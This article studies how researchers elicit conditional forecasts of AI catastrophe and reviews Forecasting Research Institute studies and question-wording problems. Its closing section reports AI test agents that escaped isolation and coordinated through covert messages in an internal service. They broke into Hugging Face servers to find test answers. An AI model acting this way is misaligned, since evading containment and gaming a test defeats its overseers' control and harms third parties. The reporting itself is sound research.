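# Asking forecasters how a near-term event would change their probability of AI catastrophe: design pitfalls and remedies

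## What a conditional risk question asks and how its answer is used

A conditional risk question asks a forecaster how likely a catastrophe is if a nearer event happens first. In research on artificial intelligence, the catastrophe is usually human extinction caused by AI before 2100. Nobody can check such a forecast in time to learn from it, and a figure such as 2% alone gives readers little to act on. The nearer event would occur within a few years or decades, and people will be able to check whether it did. Researchers put these questions to AI specialists and to superforecasters, who are generalists with an unusually accurate record on short-term questions.

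Some policy analysts want more conditional questions. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April report from the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend building forecasts around them, arguing that decision-makers neglect forecasts that don't show how their choices would change the outcome. They also want governments to decide in advance which observable events would make them reassess their plans, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research. The report is a review of methods, drafted mostly by language models under human direction, so it is better evidence of demand for conditional questions than of the quality of the answers.

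### One forecaster's numbers

A hypothetical forecaster puts the probability that AI causes human extinction before 2100 at 2%. Extinction is the target outcome, U, and 2% is her unconditional probability, P(U), which is her current estimate without supposing that any other event happens. A questionnaire then describes a conditioning event, c, in which an AI accident kills at least 100 people before 2031. She gives this event a probability, P(c), of 10%. When asked to suppose that it happens, she puts the probability of extinction at 8%, which is her conditional probability, P(U|c).

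Dividing 8% by 2% gives a relative risk of 4, meaning the accident would quadruple her current probability of extinction. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition to study AI warning signs. Epidemiologists usually divide by the risk without the event instead, which would give a larger number here.

Her three answers determine the probability of every combination of U and c happening or not happening. She gives the accident a 10% chance and extinction an 8% chance if the accident happens, so the probability of both is 10% × 8% = 0.8%. The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

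| | Extinction | No extinction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 0.8% | 9.2% | 10% |
| No accident | 1.2% | 88.8% | 90% |
| Total | 2% | 98% | 100% |

The second row holds a number that she never stated. If the accident does not happen (written ¬c, "not c"), extinction has 1.2 parts in 90, so P(U|¬c) = 1.33%. The rule at work is the law of total probability, by which the unconditional probability is the average of the two conditional ones, each weighted by how likely its condition is:

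P(U) = P(c) × P(U|c) + P(¬c) × P(U|¬c)

2% = 10% × 8% + 90% × 1.33%

If the accident would raise a forecaster's probability of extinction, its absence must therefore lower it. Here, her probability has a 10% chance of rising by 6 percentage points and a 90% chance of falling by two thirds of a point, so the expected change is zero. The first column of the table also shows that 0.8 of her 2 points of extinction risk, or 40%, is in futures where the accident happens first, while the other 60% would come without that warning. Relative risk leaves out this split.

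### Two uses for the answer

One use is to choose which warning signs to watch. A government office or a safety group can follow only a limited number of developments, and it would like them to be ones whose outcome ought to change its mind. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, published in 2024, describes a project that brought together 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about the danger from AI. Among the strongest questions resolving by 2030 was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find dangerous capabilities in an AI model.

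The answers also show how much an estimate would change with new evidence. Depending on whether the accident happened in the next few years, the invented forecaster's estimate would either quadruple from 2% to 8% or fall by a third to 1.33%. Another forecaster might also say 2% but keep that estimate whether or not the accident happened. This could be because her view is settled or because the questionnaire left out the events she cares about.

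When people disagree, the same arithmetic roughly indicates how far evidence could reduce their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the answer to one of the 2024 project's top questions would have narrowed the gap between the two camps' risk estimates by only about 5%.

### Value of information

Relative risk alone is a poor guide to which events to watch, because it ignores how likely they are. Suppose the forecaster also considers a much bigger accident, gives it a probability of 0.1%, and again puts the probability of extinction at 8% if it happens. The relative risk is still 4, but the accident almost certainly will not happen, and her estimate will then hardly change.

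Value of information takes both things into account. It is the amount by which a forecaster can expect her uncertainty about U to fall once she knows whether c happened. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a yes-or-no question with probability x,

H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

Entropy is 1 bit at a probability of 50% and zero when the answer is certain. The value of information is the entropy now, minus the average entropy after the news:

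VOI = H(P(U)) − [P(c) × H(P(U|c)) + P(¬c) × H(P(U|¬c))]

Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, define it this way and point out that it equals the mutual information between the two events, a standard quantity in information theory. McCaslin and colleagues start from another formula. In their technical appendix they measure the distance between the old probability and the new one by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a move from p to p′ is

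KL = p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂[(1 − p′)/(1 − p)]

and they average that distance over the two ways c can turn out. Here are both calculations for the invented forecaster, in bits.

| | Chance | Probability of extinction | Entropy | Fall in entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | | 2% | 0.141 | | |
| After an accident | 10% | 8% | 0.402 | −0.261 | 0.076 |
| After no accident | 90% | 1.33% | 0.102 | 0.039 | 0.002 |
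| Weighted average | | 2% | 0.132 | 0.009 | 0.009 |

The average divergence and the average fall in entropy are both 0.0093 bits, and Dai and colleagues prove that these averages are always equal. The two measures differ in the individual rows. If the accident happens, the forecaster becomes *less* certain about extinction, because 8% is closer to an even chance than 2% is, and her entropy nearly triples. A footnote in *Conditional Trees* equates the divergence with the fall in entropy when the event happens, but this is true only on average, not for that one branch. The error doesn't affect the study's scores, which are averages, but it would mislead anyone who judged a warning sign by how much certainty its appearance brings. Dai and colleagues give the example of a candidate whose chance of winning drops from 90% to 50% after a scandal. The news is plainly informative, yet entropy rises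 by 0.53 bits, while the divergence is 0.74 bits.

A figure of 0.0093 bits is hard to interpret by itself, so McCaslin and colleagues divide it by the most the forecaster could learn, which is the 0.141 bits of uncertainty that knowing the answer to U would remove. The accident question then scores 6.6%, meaning that its answer would, on average, remove about a fifteenth of her uncertainty about extinction. Dividing also makes scores comparable between forecasters. Someone who starts at one in a million has very little entropy to lose, so without the division every question would look worthless for that person compared with the same question for someone at 20%.

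On this scale the bigger, rarer accident scores about 0.05%, less than a hundredth of the ordinary accident's score, even though both have the same relative risk. A rare event can still score high if it accounts for enough of the total risk. One superforecaster in the *Conditional Trees* study put the probability of extinction at 0.1% and the probability of a certain event at 0.5%, but would have raised the extinction forecast to 10% if the event happened. Half of that forecaster's total extinction risk therefore came from scenarios in which the event happens, and the formula gives a score of 25% of the maximum, the figure McCaslin and colleagues report.

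The formula requires P(c). McCaslin and colleagues admit that their interviewers forgot to ask for it when they collected conditional probabilities as the specialists thought up events, but the later surveys included it. The order of the questions can also depend on the measure used. Dai and colleagues note that likelihood ratios, entropy measures and the size of the change in belief can rank the same questions differently.

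### Supposing an event and learning of it

Both uses treat the 8% as a prediction of the probability the forecaster would give if she learned that the accident had happened, although today she is only supposing it. The arithmetic does not guarantee that the two probabilities match. The interview script in *Conditional Trees* mixes supposing and learning in one sentence, which opens with "Supposing" and then asks for an "updated probability". McCaslin and colleagues say they do not know whether people make conditional forecasts accurately. They propose returning to the participants after the 2030 questions resolve, to check whether their new estimates of extinction risk match the ones their earlier answers implied. Psychologists have compared supposing with learning in laboratory studies on other topics, and people tend to change their judgments less when they only suppose the evidence.

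Even a forecaster who knows her own mind perfectly could misjudge how much an event would change her probability, because real news arrives with details and in stages. CruxBench illustrates this with prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a shared probability. Dai and colleagues had language models propose near-term questions bearing on 293 market questions, then compared the average market price in the 24 hours before each near-term question was settled with the average in the 24 hours after. For a market on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre in October 2025 would be returned by the end of the year, several models asked whether the police would arrest a suspect. When the police arrested two, the price rose from about 24% to about 43%, a change worth 0.135 bits. Another model asked whether a suspect would be arrested *and charged*. The charges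 came four days later, after traders had taken in most of the news, and the measured change was 0.002 bits.

A trader who imagined beforehand that a suspect would be arrested and charged would presumably have counted the arrest as part of the news, but the market had already absorbed the arrest by the time the charges came. The accident question has the same problem. By the time an inquiry confirms the hundredth death, the first reports may already have moved the forecaster most of the way to 8%, so a researcher who asked her the day before the finding and the day after would see almost no change. If no accident happens, there may be no news at all, and her estimate may just fall gradually from 2% towards 1.33% as the deadline approaches. In CruxBench, 64% of the proposed questions ended this way, with time running out.

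Market data are useful because they record changes that people made with money at stake, but they cannot settle the matter for AI risk. Each market shows how the price changed after c or after ¬c, never both, so Dai and colleagues can score a model's questions only as a group, not individually. They also have to assume that the price represents a belief and that the news in question moved it. Finally, a market on human extinction could not pay the traders who correctly bet that it would happen.

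### How an answer can fail

The forecaster's 8% can be incoherent, insincere, or sincere but a poor prediction of what she will later think. These are flaws in it as an account of her own thinking, separate from whether 8% is right about the world, which nobody may ever be able to establish.

Answers are incoherent when together they break the rules of probability. If the questionnaire had also asked for P(U|¬c), the forecaster might well have said 2%, reasoning that her estimate wouldn't change if the event didn't happen. But then P(U) would be 10% × 8% + 90% × 2% = 2.6%, and she has already said 2%. A researcher can catch this with arithmetic, without knowing anything about AI. Such incoherence is common. The forecasters whom McCaslin and colleagues surveyed often initially gave numbers that made extinction together with the nearer event more likely than extinction alone.

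An insincere answer differs from what the forecaster believes. She may think 8% but write 3%, because she doesn't want to look alarmist or because a careless answer is rewarded as well as a considered one. The calculator can't detect this, since with 3% in place of 8%, P(U|¬c) becomes 1.89% and the table still adds up. A check that rejects incoherent answers may even teach people to give coherent numbers they don't believe, so the coherence of a format's answers doesn't show that they are sincere.

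In the last failure, the forecaster passes both tests but misjudges how she would react. She answers 8% honestly and makes no arithmetic error, but when the accident happens, her probability is 4%. This distorts the researcher's results more than the gap between 8% and 4% suggests. An approximation in CruxBench shows that, for small changes, the value of information grows roughly with the square of the change. If her probability rises by 2 points instead of the 6 she predicted, and her other two answers stand, the accident's score falls from 6.6% of the maximum to 0.9%. A researcher who ranked warning signs by her first answers would credit the accident with about seven times the information it carried, and would discover the error only by asking her again after the accident.

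## What AI risk studies have asked and what they got

The main studies of conditional AI risk come from one organisation, the Forecasting Research Institute, and share some participants. The eight superforecasters who rated questions for McCaslin and colleagues had already taken part in the Institute's adversarial collaboration, and the Institute says the specialists in the two projects overlapped substantially. Where the two studies agree, each therefore only weakly confirms the other.

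### From interview to survey

McCaslin and colleagues began by interviewing 21 specialists and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They found the specialists through their funder and their own contacts, and 13 of the 21 put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 above 10%, so the group doesn't represent AI researchers as a whole. Each interviewee gave an unconditional probability, thought of events that would change it, and gave a new probability supposing each event happened. The researchers offered a cash prize for the most valuable ideas and wrote 75 forecasting questions from the interviews.

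At 20 minutes a question, rating all 75 would have taken each forecaster 25 hours. The researchers instead ran a quick filtering round, in which the eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. Five colleagues who knew the specialists' views well ranked the questions on the specialists' behalf, but they were poor stand-ins. For events due by 2030, their rankings tended to go in the opposite direction from the specialists' own later scores. The researchers had also kept one question drawn at random from the bottom half of the rankings. It was about AI systems buying goods and services on their own, and the specialists placed it second of seven. The filter may well have removed some questions that were better than the ones it kept.

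The main survey followed in July 2023. The eight superforecasters answered 13 questions, with instructions to spend about 20 minutes on each. Eleven specialists, who had less time, each answered three or six questions chosen at random, so each question had only four to six specialists. Everyone received a fixed sum for finishing. Participants first stated P(U), then P(c) and P(U|c) for each event, and the survey software prompted them to revise inconsistent answers. On average, the superforecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.25% and the specialists put it at 16.8%.

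As a way of generating questions, the method did well. The superforecasters' answers gave the interview questions resolving by 2030 nine times the value of information of popular questions from forecasting platforms (p = 0.025). The study is much weaker as a ranking of warning signs, since none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant. These are the mean relative risks for the interview events due by 2030:

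| Event by 2030 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems shut many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs ("administrative disempowerment") | 13.4 | 1.9 |
| After a costly incident, developers or experts conclude that a top lab's AI behaved deceptively | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Experts judge that extinction-level pathogens are possible and will be affordable to make | 1.9 | 0.8 |
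| Governments bring AI into nuclear weapons control, or nuclear experts worry about it | 1.5 | not asked |
| The US and China race on AI, or private investment is very high with no dominant company | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| AI systems buy over $1 million of goods and services a year on their own | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The specialists' average over their six events is about 1.3. The study's figure is 1.2 because it also includes a question from a forecasting platform. Taken at face value, the first row means superforecasters would react far more strongly than specialists to AI systems locking people out of ordinary life.

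### One strong opinion in a panel of eight

The published average of 13.4 comes almost entirely from one person, the superforecaster mentioned above whose estimate would have gone from 0.1% to 10%, a ratio of 100. According to McCaslin and colleagues, the other seven had an average ratio of about 1. Three of them would not have changed their estimate and one would have lowered it. Seven ratios of 1 and one of 100 average 13.4.

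Other reasonable summaries of the same answers give very different results. The last three rows below are calculated from the published figures and treat the other seven forecasters as unmoved, which is nearly true.

| Summary of the eight answers | Relative risk |
|---|---|
| Mean of the eight ratios (published) | 13.4 |
| Mean P(U\|c) divided by mean P(U) | about 6 |
| Geometric mean of the ratios | about 1.8 |
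| Median ratio | 1 |

McCaslin and colleagues considered whether the answer was a slip, such as a misplaced decimal point, and concluded that it was probably genuine. They also defend using means, arguing that in a panel this small, one unusual opinion may represent a real faction in the wider population, which a median would hide. That is a fair reason to report the opinion, but a panel of eight is too small to show whether one in eight forecasters thinks this way or one in a thousand. The mean also makes it look as if the panel agreed on a large effect, when seven of its members did not see one. Publishing every ratio, as the study does in a chart, avoids having to choose between the mean and the median.

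The specialists' average ratio of 1.9 depends less on any one answer, even though there were only five specialists. Removing the highest ratio, 3, lowers the average to about 1.6.

The same problem affects the comparison across all the 2030 events. The published mean relative risk was 3.6 for the superforecasters and 1.2 for the specialists, but the middle half of the superforecasters' answers ran from 1.0 to 1.5, and the middle half of the specialists' from 1.0 to 1.2. Most people in both groups thought most of these events would barely change their estimates. Without the disempowerment row, the superforecasters' remaining six means average about 1.9.

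Even with large panels, relative risk would be an awkward way to compare these two groups, because its maximum depends on a person's starting probability. No probability can exceed 100%, so someone who starts at 16.8% can never report a relative risk above 6, while someone who starts at 0.1% can report one as high as 1,000. Suppose both groups saw evidence that multiplied the odds of extinction (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) by ten. A forecaster at 0.25% would move to about 2.4%, a relative risk of nearly 10. One at 16.8% would move to about 67%, a relative risk of 4. The evidence would be equally strong for both, but the sceptic would look more than twice as responsive. Percentage points mislead in the opposite direction, since the first forecaster gains about 2 points and the second gains about 50. A researcher comparing groups that start this far apart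 should also report the change in odds.

The study uses both of the first two methods in the table. In a follow-up in early 2024, seven of the superforecasters considered four events together and gave probabilities for all sixteen combinations of the events happening or not. This time the researchers averaged the probabilities before dividing. If all four events happened, the panel's estimate of extinction risk would rise by a factor of 10.7, and if none did, it would fall to 0.3 times its present level. Calculated this way, the superforecasters' relative risk for all four events is lower than the 13.4 published for the disempowerment event alone, even though that event was one of the four.

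The panel's average P(U) had also risen, from 0.25% in July 2023 to 0.94%. One superforecaster had gone from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%, while the other five had not changed. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the news of the intervening months or the exercise of thinking through scenarios could explain the two revisions. Either way, both people multiplied their unconditional estimates by about four in less than a year, a larger change than most answers in the main survey gave for any single event.

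The researchers warn that there is little experimental evidence on how best to elicit conditional forecasts, and add that their own team often finds such questions hard to understand and answer.

### Two camps and eight weeks of argument

The adversarial collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) gave participants much more time. In April and May 2023, 11 "sceptics" (nine superforecasters and two specialists) worked with 11 "concerned" participants (all specialists). The researchers paid them by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, including time for reading, online debate and video calls in which members of the two camps had to summarise each other's views.

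The target outcome was human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, defined as at least a million years with either a population below one million or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. At the end of the project, the median concerned participant put the probability of this existential catastrophe at 20%, down from 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%, up from 0.10%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited policy responses to AI, so part of this small convergence was due to news.

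Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions about possible warning signs and about an hour on each of four more. For every event they gave P(c) and P(U|c), and the researchers calculated P(U|¬c) from these. None of the events due by 2030 would have done much to reconcile the camps. The one that would have helped most was the METR question, which asked whether METR or a similar group would find that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In a typical pairing of one sceptic with one concerned participant, learning the answer would on average shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, which is the 5% reduction mentioned earlier.

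Part of the reason is arithmetical. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that a sceptic at 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of later rising above 1%, because 10% × 1% is already 0.1%. A group that starts so low has to expect most news to leave its forecast about the same. The METR question fits this pattern, since the median sceptic would have gone from 0.1% to 1% if the finding came, but saw only a 1% chance that it would.

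Rosenberg and colleagues summarised each group by its median, which creates the reverse of the problem with the 13.4. For six of the questions, including whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year and whether the government would require testing of AI systems before deployment, the median person in both camps would have learned nothing. On the sceptics' best 2030 question, the median score was 1.15% of the maximum value of information, but when the researchers took each sceptic's own best question, the median was 9.5%. For the concerned group, the figures were 2.4% and 5.3%. Different people would watch for different events, and the median for a single question hides this. The personal figures are probably too high, however, because picking the highest of up to 37 rough answers tends to select overestimates.

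### Ten minutes and an hour

Two of the subjects came up twice in the collaboration, first as ten-minute questions and later as hour-long ones with more careful wording. These are the median probabilities of existential catastrophe if the event happens:

| Event by 2030 | Group | Ten-minute question | Hour-long question |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds dangerous capabilities | Sceptics | 0.25% | 1% |
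| | Concerned | 20% | 25% |
| AI kills large and increasing numbers of people in two separate incidents | Sceptics | 0.32% | 1.3% |
| | Concerned | 37% | 17% |

The sceptics' answers quadrupled in both cases. The concerned group's quick answer implied that the deadly incidents would raise their estimate well above their unconditional 20% to 25%, but their slower answer implied that the incidents would lower it. Nobody can say how much of this came from the extra time, because the wording also changed and the participants kept debating between the two questions. McCaslin and colleagues, however, found that their eight superforecasters gave broadly similar answers at one minute and at 20 minutes, with some notable exceptions. The collaboration's figures are still a reason not to treat a quick conditional answer as a settled opinion.

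A reader asked why a warning of this kind should nearly double the risk, as the specialists' 1.9 in the first study implied, instead of prompting governments and companies to act. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that very few specialists had answered, and that they might not expect disempowerment by AI systems to provoke a useful response, whereas the concerned group in the collaboration mostly did expect one after mass deaths. If so, the two results are compatible, and "a warning shot" is too vague a category to have a single relative risk. The Institute said that chance could also explain the difference.

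### A condition that came true early

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, used a much larger panel and a target outcome that people will be able to check within a few years. In it, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated that probability again under thirteen scenarios in which large language models had reached certain capabilities by early 2026.

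The median specialist put the unconditional risk at 0.3% a year. The median rose to 1.5% when specialists assumed that an AI model had matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of problems about experiments that have gone wrong. The generalists' answers were similar. Most participants did not expect a model to match the teams until after 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute checked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

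Conditional questions are meant for this situation. The event has happened, so the forecasters' estimate should now be about 1.5% if nothing else has changed. The Institute's summary gives no second round of answers from the same people, but a different panel later answered a very similar question. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, approached the Institute in August 2025 about a trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports a survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity specialists and 17 virologists. Before they saw the trial's result, their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the earlier panel's estimate from *before* the test result. The later survey's definition of an outbreak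 was if anything broader, since it also counted $1 trillion in damage.

This doesn't prove that anyone failed to follow through on a conditional forecast. The two panels were different, and some members of the second may not have known about o3's score. Others may have known and decided that a written test is weaker evidence of real danger than the first panel had thought. An odd result in the first study supports this last explanation. When the specialists supposed that AI had already enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, which is a dangerous ability and not a test score, their median was only 1.25%. The medians are too uncertain to rank the two scenarios, but the test score should hardly have raised the estimate as much as the ability itself.

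Assuming half of non-experts could make the virus, the same specialists' median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. This kind of answer is more useful to a government than a relative risk alone, because it compares two policies under the same hypothetical threat.

### Before and after a real result

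Unlike the other research teams, Parry and colleagues returned to their panel once the trial's result was known. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three basic laboratory tasks. The panel had predicted success rates of 12% for novices with internet access only and 27% for those who also had language models. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%, so the models made no detectable difference.

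Of the 65 forecasters who answered again three months after the first survey, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The panel had expected the models to help a good deal, yet nearly half of these forecasters did not treat the models' failure to help as a reason to change their estimates.

The forecasters also estimated outbreak risk under different hypothetical results for a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If only 5% of the novices with language models succeeded, the median outbreak risk was 0.3%. At 25% it was 0.7%, and at 50% it was 1.3%. Parry and colleagues therefore say that a fivefold improvement from language models would come with about twice the risk. That doubling compares the risk under one hypothetical result with the risk under another. The AI extinction studies instead define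 relative risk against the unconditional forecast, which was 0.2% in the follow-up. By that definition, 0.7% is about three and a half times the risk. Relative risks from different studies are therefore comparable only if they use the same kind of baseline.

The supposed results are hard to compare with the real one. Forecasters' risk estimate more than doubled when the supposed figure rose from 5% to 25%, but fell by only a third when they learned that the true figure was 5% and not 27%. The real trial used models from mid-2025, while the imagined one would use models from 2026, which are better evidence of what people could do in 2028. The estimates are also rounded medians, and they are so small that a change in the second decimal place alters the ratio considerably.

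### What the designs share

In all of these studies, people estimated how likely they would think the risk was if something were true, and the researchers treated the difference between that estimate and another one they gave as the effect of the evidence. In the two studies of AI extinction and collapse, participants gave P(U) before any conditional probability, so they had that number in mind when they gave the rest. Both studies paid people for their time or for finishing the survey, but could not reward accuracy because the outcome may not be known until 2100. Both also used panels of people the researchers already knew to be worried or doubtful about AI, so nobody can separate the effect of being a specialist from the effect of being worried.

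None of the Institute's accounts describes an experiment on question design, such as a split-ballot test, in which randomly chosen halves of a panel get different versions of a question. McCaslin and colleagues shuffled the order of the events within each part of their survey. This stops one order from favouring an event but doesn't measure how order affects the answers. They had no comparison group that gave conditional probabilities without first stating P(U), and none that received the same event in different words.

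The published results also don't compare each person's conditional forecast with what that person later thought. Parry and colleagues came closest. Their first survey asked how different results of the trial would change people's estimates of outbreak risk, and the follow-up recorded the estimates of 65 of the same people after they had seen the real result. They published only a comparison of the before and after figures, but the Institute should be able to make the individual comparison from answers it already has, years before the 2030 questions in *Conditional Trees* resolve.

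## Wording the event and saying how it is to be supposed

To answer a conditional question, a forecaster has to know which event to imagine and what else would change with it. Designers usually focus on describing the event and rely on the word "if" to convey the rest. The wording of either part can change the answer severalfold, even when the forecaster is careful and honest.

### The clairvoyance test

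Decision analysts check an event's description with a thought experiment called the clairvoyance test. They imagine someone who knows every future fact but not what the question's author meant. The wording passes if this clairvoyant could answer yes or no without asking for an explanation.

The question about an AI accident that kills at least 100 people before 2031 would fail the clairvoyant test. The clairvoyant would know about every death, but she would still have to ask whether the 100 people must die in a single accident, whether a car crash counts if the human driver was also at fault, and whether a military drone picking the wrong target counts as an accident. The adversarial collaboration's METR question had a similar problem. It depended partly on whether AI models could avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment, and a reader asked whether keeping copies with several cloud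 providers would be enough.

Many of the questions in the appendix by McCaslin and colleagues leave the hardest judgment to "a panel of experts". A clairvoyant can foresee what a panel will decide only if she knows that someone will convene it and who will sit on it. One question instead names a judge, asking whether the philosopher Joe Carlsmith will say he is at least 90% confident that an AI fitting his own definition of an advanced, planning system exists. A clairvoyant could answer that question, but the event is now partly about Carlsmith's opinion.

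A question can also pass the test and still be a poor warning sign. Another question in the appendix is whether the combined speed of the ten fastest supercomputers on the TOP500 list will grow more than a hundredfold in a year. Anyone could check this, but companies don't have to enter their AI data centres in the list, so the answer might not reflect the growth that matters.

### What happened to one expert's idea

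The "administrative disempowerment" event, labelled CX30 in the appendix, began as a few lines from an interview with an expert. The expert imagined a "warning shot" in which AI leaves many people "locked out of control of their own destiny" in some important administrative area, for example by putting them on a blacklist. The event would cause significant harm and the response to it would be inadequate.

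The question writers turned this into five alternatives, any one of which is enough if it happens by 2030.

| What AI systems do | People affected in one country | Minimum duration | Comparison given to forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze financial assets | 1% of the population, or assets worth 0.5% of GDP | 1 year | UK banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 |
| Stop people voting in a democracy | 5% of citizens of voting age | One national election | About 2.5% of Americans of voting age cannot vote because of a felony |
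| Restrict travel | Over 3% of residents | 3 months | 81,000 people were on the US No Fly List in 2016 |
| Restrict legal parts of the internet | Over 10% of the population | 3 months | None |
| Legally restrict housing or jobs | Over 5% of citizens | 1 year | About 0.2% of Americans are on a sex offender registry |

The criteria give forecasters numbers, and the comparisons show how far most of the thresholds are above present practice. People could also settle most of the question from public records. But the criteria no longer mention the inadequate response, and they require significant harm only as far as the thresholds imply it. The phrase "AI systems are responsible for", used in most of the alternatives, is also vague. If officials decide whom to ban from flying and software checks the names at the airport, the clairvoyant would have to ask whether the officials or the software are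 responsible.

Some of this loss was deliberate. McCaslin and colleagues told their writers to keep as much of the expert's intention as possible, but also to adjust thresholds or remove elements that made an event too unlikely or too certain. They say these changes usually made the questions simpler too. But the conditional probability that the expert gave in the interview applied to the original event, so a researcher who rewrites an event has to ask for the probability again.

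### The mildest case and the worst

An event defined by a threshold includes everything above it. In CX30, the mildest case could be mundane. The event would happen if fraud-detection software wrongly froze 800,000 UK bank accounts, each belonging to a different person, and the banks took a year to fix the mistake. Those account holders would be more than 1% of the UK's 2020 population of about 67 million. The event would also happen if an AI system beyond its operators' control shut a tenth of a country out of the internet.

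The one superforecaster who reacted strongly to CX30 gave it only a 0.5% chance, while the other seven gave it 18% on average. They may just disagree about the world, but we would also expect this pattern if the seven had imagined something like the frozen bank accounts and the one had imagined the loss of control.

The accident question shows how much the choice of picture matters. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 9% chance of an accident that kills between 100 and 1,000 people and a 1% chance of one that kills more. She would put extinction at 4% after the smaller accident and 44% after the larger one. Nine tenths of the accidents she expects are small, so her answer for "at least 100 deaths" should be

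0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 44% = 8%

If she pictures only the smaller accident, she'll say 4%, and if she pictures only the larger one, she'll say 44%. Her relative risk could therefore be 2, 4 or 22 without any change in her beliefs. A designer can reduce the problem by asking about accidents within a range, such as 100 to 1,000 deaths, or by telling forecasters to weigh the possible cases by their likelihood. Using several ranges requires a separate probability for each, and people often give nearly the same answer for events of very different severity.

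### Harm tied to a response

CX50 combines an event with the world's reaction to it. For it to occur, AI systems must, by 2050, kill more than a million people within a year, without any human having intended the deaths. A panel must then find, within two years, that the global response has lowered the chance of a similar disaster in the next three years by less than 10%.

A high conditional probability here could mean that forecasters are alarmed by the deaths, by the failure to respond, or by both. The answer for "no" is even harder to interpret, because "no" covers futures without mass deaths as well as futures in which mass deaths lead to strong regulation. Governments would want to tell these futures apart, since they can influence the response to mass deaths.

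When the Forecasting Research Institute put its questions on Manifold, a betting site that mainly uses play money, it separated the catastrophe from the response to it. Traders could bet on whether the response would be insufficient *if* AI killed more than a million people. In Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, the probability of AI reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 was 66% after a catastrophe with an insufficient response and 4% after one with an adequate response. Apparently only two people had traded, so the prices are weak evidence as forecasts, but they show how large a difference a question combining the two parts could obscure. Estimating the risk given only the deaths also requires the probability that the response is insufficient. If that probability were 20%, the risk would be about 16%, and if it were 80%, the risk would be about 54%.

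Experts use "warning shot" for very different combinations of event and response. The expert behind CX30 had a poor response in mind, while another imagined an AI disaster that leads to close cooperation between the US, China and other countries. The question writers turned the second idea into a question about an intergovernmental body with a budget of at least $20 million, but left out the disaster. For a third prompt, about costly accidents and political indifference, they replaced the indifference with a second accident at least two years after the first. No panel is needed to check whether a second accident happened, but one could happen despite a serious response.

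### Missing and mistaken dates

Several of the 75 questions have a date in the list but no deadline in their text. One asks whether the world economy will grow by more than 70% over three years, and another whether anyone will create a biological weapon capable of killing everyone. A forecaster who saw only the text would not know whether to imagine either event happening in 2030, with decades left for an extinction before 2100, or in 2095, with only five years left. An event with no deadline is also more likely, because it has more time to happen.

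In several other questions, the deadline in the text doesn't match the year the question is listed under. A question about deep learning hitting a wall is listed under 2032 but has to be settled by 2030, and the question about the intergovernmental body is listed under 2030 but runs until 2050. None of these questions reached the main survey, so the errors did not affect its results.

Even a clear deadline leaves some uncertainty about timing. An event that may happen "by 2050" could happen at any time over more than twenty years, and an early occurrence would probably be stronger evidence about the speed of AI development than a late one. For events with distant deadlines, designers can ask about shorter periods separately.

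### ZA50 and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is close enough to one of the events in *Conditional Trees* to be used to test that event's wording.

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test that required them to exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards. The company meant to keep them isolated from each other and from the internet (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). But they found a way to leave each other messages in an internal software service and used the same service to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test, using leaked credentials and previously unknown security flaws. They ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, according to OpenAI's technical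 report.

Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research studied the agents' conduct for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face. OpenAI limited the investigation to the week of the attack, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

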